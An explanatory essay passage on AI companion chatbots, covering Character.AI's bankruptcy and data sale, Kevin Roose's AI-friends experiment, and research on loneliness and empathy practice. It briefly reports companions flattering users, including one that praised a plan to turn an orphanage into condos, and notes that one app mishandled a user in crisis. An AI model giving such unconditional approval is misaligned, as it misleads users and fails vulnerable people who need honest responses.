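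Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It listed assets and debts of between $50 million and $100 million each, and said it would close the platform if no buyer wanted to run it, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

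The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company registered one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required disclosure, and Dupré identifies the backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bid was $10 million and that the proposed agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or pass on the data. The data included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that bankruptcy did not release it from that promise.

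Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says adults' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and data will not.

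Excluding minors only partly addresses the most serious objection. The attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that users wrote as minors. Some of those users are now adults, and others may have given a false age. The new owner has promised to maintain Character.AI's privacy standards, but how binding that promise is will depend on the terms the court approves. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of that month.

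## Whether an AI can be a friend: Roose's verdict, the replies and the evidence

At the end of the month Roose still much preferred his human friends, but he called the AI ones "a positive addition to my life" and expected to be a little sad when he deleted them. He had begun the experiment thinking that AI friendship would prove "fundamentally hollow". He agreed that the programs had no thoughts, emotions or desires, but he had become convinced that "it's not going to matter much".

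Roose concludes that AI companions lack what he values most in his friends, that millions of people will grow close to them anyway, and that better-designed companions could help people practise for human company. These three claims need separate evidence, because a companion could fail as a friend and still be popular, or be good practice without being a friend.

### Friends who could have chosen not to care

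Roose wrote that he loves his friends and his wife because they are surprising, can choose whether to listen to him, and care about him although nobody programmed them to. Without those qualities, he thought, he might as well be chatting with his robot vacuum cleaner. He does not love his friends for answering his texts instantly or sending him "horoscope-quality platitudes", or his wife for agreeing with everything he says. At the end of the column, he asked Peter, his AI therapist, for a profound observation about human friendship. Peter answered that "true connections transcend superficiality", and Roose replied drily that he couldn't have said it better himself.

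A program built to respond warmly to every user cannot be a friend if friendship requires somebody who could have withheld it. Its help may still be worth having. Newton compared Roose's companions to his own therapist, whom he pays and who is not his friend either. The therapist mostly listens, supports him and reflects back what he says, and Newton had found this "absolutely transformative."

Cardinell went further. When Roose raised the objection that chatbots are only neural networks predicting the next word, Cardinell answered on Hard Fork that people are only brains run by neurons. He thought the important question was what a companion could do for its user, and he asked why it should matter whether a human or an AI was on the other end if it helped. He also argued that companions fill gaps where there is no one, and mentioned a user with stage-four cancer who needed more support than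 the people around him could give day after day. Cardinell's partner, whose mother had dementia, had plenty of friends but did not want every conversation with them to be about losing her. Newton said that at 15, when he was terrified of coming out, it might have been very useful to try a few questions on a bot.

In these cases the gap is narrower than Cardinell's phrase suggests. The cancer patient and the carer both had people who cared about them and lacked only someone who would never tire of the subject. A chatbot can fill that kind of gap more easily than it can replace a whole circle of friends.

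Researchers have tested whether it matters who is on the other end. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, summarise earlier experiments in which people who did not know the source rated language models' replies as more empathic than the average human's. Once people learned that a message came from an AI, most felt less heard. These findings at least partly answer Cardinell's question, since they show that people value the same words differently depending on the source. His customers may differ, because they know from the start that they are talking to an AI and choose it anyway.

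In 2026 the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues published a study directly comparing human and AI companionship. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student, a second chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15, when only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of chatting reduced their loneliness no more than journaling did.

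Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of kind words cannot explain the result. But the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot offers them no chance to give it.

This fits Roose's view that something is missing when only one side of a relationship has a life of its own. But Roose stressed his friends' freedom, and the students' partners had less, because the researchers had paired them at random and asked them to send at least one meaningful message a day. Loneliness fell anyway, which favours Li's explanation over Roose's. There are also more ordinary explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human partners had met briefly in the laboratory, and that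 a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. To test Roose's explanation, researchers would have to keep the messages the same and vary whether the partner seemed to be writing by choice.

The result is also consistent with much of Cardinell's case. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thought AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

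### Millions of users, with gains and losses

Roose predicted that within a few years millions of people would form intimate relationships with chatbots, and that readers would one day discover that someone they knew, possibly their own child, had an AI friend. High school students had already told him they had AI friends. A national survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion by 2025, and that more than half did so at least a few times a month.

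People can use a companion chatbot without feeling close to it. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot in their own words. If even a modest share of the teenagers and adults who use companions feel the same, Roose's prediction of millions seems likely to hold.

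He also expected these users to be more ordinary than the stereotypical "incels and shut-ins". Cardinell supported this with his company's figures, saying that Nomi's users were about 60% male and spread fairly evenly across ages. On the forums, Roose found people who used companions to explore new interests or to discuss subjects their human friends were sick of hearing about. Many said they felt less alone. Roose believed that companions could be good for some people's mental health. But he worried that some apps only distracted users from their loneliness, and that as the technology improved, people attached to an AI would miss out on human relationships.

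For evidence of the benefits, Roose relied on *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. In the survey, 23% said that Replika stimulated their contact with people, 8% said that it displaced that contact, and 30 students volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers recruited the students by email from a list of the app's users and collected the answers in late 2021. Replika then combined a language model with prepared material, some of it by clinical psychologists, and immediately referred users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to crisis lines. The apps Roose tried in 2024 ran on newer models and, as Nomi's case shows, not all of them handled a crisis this way.

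In November 2025 the same journal published a critical response to the survey by Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz, who argued that it left out how Replika had been marketed and used. Zimmerman told SOCKS, a research group at the University of Vermont, that the Stanford researchers seemed willing to accept the company's account of its product. 404 Media reported that Bethanie Maples, the survey's lead author, also ran an educational AI company. In a reply that the critics reproduce on their blog, The Luddite, the researchers defended their work as a rigorous study of student well-being. The students' accounts of surviving a crisis deserve to be taken seriously, but they cannot show how often the app helps or harms people who try it.

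A randomised trial can give better evidence of a companion app's effects, because chance decides who uses it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and whether they feel they belong.

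The one difference was that, after one and two weeks, the Replika group expressed a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support or for company. They averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against about 1.5 in the word-game group. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. The early difference could mean that the chatbot made people want company, or that it left them wanting something it could not provide.

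People who saw Replika as more humanlike were also much more likely to say it had improved their dealings with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on day 21, where 1 would be a perfect match). Yet they did not score higher on social health. Users' own sense of benefit may therefore be a poor guide to whether anything has changed, which is also a problem for Cardinell's evidence, because most of it is what satisfied users told him. The trial could have missed small effects, and its ten minutes a day is far less than the several hours Cardinell reported for Nomi's active users.

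The Character.AI survey covered heavier and more typical use, but without random assignment. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, with a standardised coefficient of −0.48, roughly half the usual spread in scores. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a great deal. Overall, more intensive use went with higher well-being, so why people used the app mattered more than how long they spent on it.

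Stanford's own summary, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, presents this as a sequence in which users with few friends "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support". Users answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether the loneliness came before or after they sought support. Unhappy people may simply be more likely to want a companion, and the survey did find that users with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose.

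The same team then followed a similar group of Character.AI users for about a year. Of 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. How people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. But those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Multiplied together, these two links gave an indirect association of only −0.02, so a person well above average in chatbot use would be expected to have very slightly lower well-being by this route.

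This is the pattern that Roose feared, on a very small scale. But the causation could also run the other way, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey. Someone who lost a partner or moved to a new city during the year might have seen fewer people first and then turned to a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the participants also did not return, and those who did had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for those they had measured.

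So far, trials lasting two or three weeks have found little lasting effect on loneliness in either direction. Surveys have found more unhappiness among people who want company from a chatbot, but haven't established whether the unhappiness or the wish for a chatbot's company came first. Roose expected companions to draw some users towards other people and others away from them. If both happen, the effects could cancel out in a trial's average even though many users' lives had changed.

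### Companions as practice for human company

Roose did not want the largest AI companies to focus on making realistic friends or partners, because he thought the risks of misbehaviour and manipulation were too great. But if companions "can be made responsibly", he could support them as the social equivalent of a flight simulator, a safe place to practise conversation before trying it with people.

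Roose wanted companions to be less predictable, bring up new topics, and try to understand their users more deeply. He also wanted companies to switch off their most exploitative features, such as the paid pictures. He was optimistic that, with these problems solved, AI friendship could add to human socialising instead of displacing it.

The surprise and initiative Roose asked for would make companions more like the friends he had described. But programming a companion to disagree or change the subject would not give it the freedom he valued in people. This may not matter when a companion is used for practice, since people can learn from a simulation they know isn't real, as pilots do.

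Newton worried that companions were the wrong kind of simulator. He thought that people grow up partly through uncomfortable encounters, in which others are rude to them or leave them out, and he struggled to see how someone used to bots that were "nothing but warm and loving" would succeed among people who are not. He was most concerned about the young, who might come to expect the same from everyone. A flight simulator is useful because it shows the consequences of a bad landing, whereas Turing still expressed pride in Newton when he said he was about to turn an orphanage into condos.

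Cardinell said he saw the reverse. Users had told him they had not loved themselves before they had a Nomi. One user, who was depressed and in a loveless marriage, had found the motivation to exercise and change his diet, and had lost about 30 pounds. These are real benefits if the accounts are accurate, but they do not answer Newton's question about how such users would get on with less supportive people.

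Two experiments have tested whether people learn social skills from simulated conversations. In the first, Louie, Shah and colleagues had 94 novice counsellors talk by text with simulated patients (*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, 2025). Half only practised, while the other half also received feedback from a language model, which pointed out strengths and weaknesses in their replies and suggested alternatives. The session took 75 minutes, and the researchers compared each counsellor's conversations before and after the practice.

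Among the counsellors who only practised, the share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. In the feedback group it rose by 5.4 points, an increase too small to be statistically reliable. The difference between the groups was large (0.72 standard deviations). The feedback group also improved at asking questions and at reflecting back what patients had said. The last patient was less forthcoming about emotions than the earlier ones, which may account for some of the decline, but both groups faced that change.

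Both groups also gave less unsuitable advice, because the researchers had instructed the simulated patients to resist suggestions and the counsellors learned to make fewer. But the patients reacted the same way whether or not they were shown empathy, so the counsellors had no reason to keep showing it. People apparently learn whatever behaviour a simulation rewards, which bears directly on Newton's worry. A companion that approves of everything gives its user no reason to correct mistakes, and may even teach that tactlessness has no consequences.

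Practice without feedback also made the counsellors more confident in their listening skills, although those skills had not improved. A lonely user who felt readier to meet people after a month with a companion could also be overestimating their social skills.

In the second experiment, Lend an Ear, Kumar and colleagues asked 968 American adults to comfort a chatbot that played someone with a serious problem, such as a lost job or a parent's cancer. Each participant had three conversations of about four minutes. Between conversations, some received no help, some watched two short videos by a communication expert, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, and some received both the videos and the feedback.

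| Help between conversations | Share who reliably improved |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Videos | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 21.6% |
| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% |

Practice alone again had almost no effect. The coach produced a large average gain, but even with both kinds of help, about three quarters of the participants did not improve by more than chance could explain. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown a good deal of understanding, but the language model that scored them agreed in only 9% of cases. People who described themselves as empathic did no better than the rest.

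GPT-4o both coached the participants and scored their conversations, using the same principles, so they may partly have learned how to get high scores from it. A separate test with 150 people makes this less worrying, because they usually preferred the conversations that GPT-4o had scored higher, at least when the scores were far apart.

These results support Roose's idea of a social simulator, but not the kind of companion he had spent the month with. The benefit came from a coach that told people what they were doing wrong, and Roose did not ask for one among his design changes. A companion app could add one, though a company that profits from users' affection might hesitate to tell them that they interrupt too much or give bad advice.

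It is also unclear how much of this learning would carry over to conversations with real people. Both experiments tested participants on further simulated conversations, almost immediately after the training. Neither measured whether the counsellors listened better to real clients, or whether participants in Lend an Ear were later more comforting to a friend. Lend an Ear also dealt with the kind of support that strangers and colleagues give each other, whereas friends and partners can draw on a shared past, which a companion chatbot has to invent.

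Roose described only one lasting benefit for his own friendships, and it came from writing the companions' backstories, for which he had to work out which qualities he wanted in a friend. He told Newton that he had found this very useful and would recommend it to others, although it "has nothing to do with the AI".
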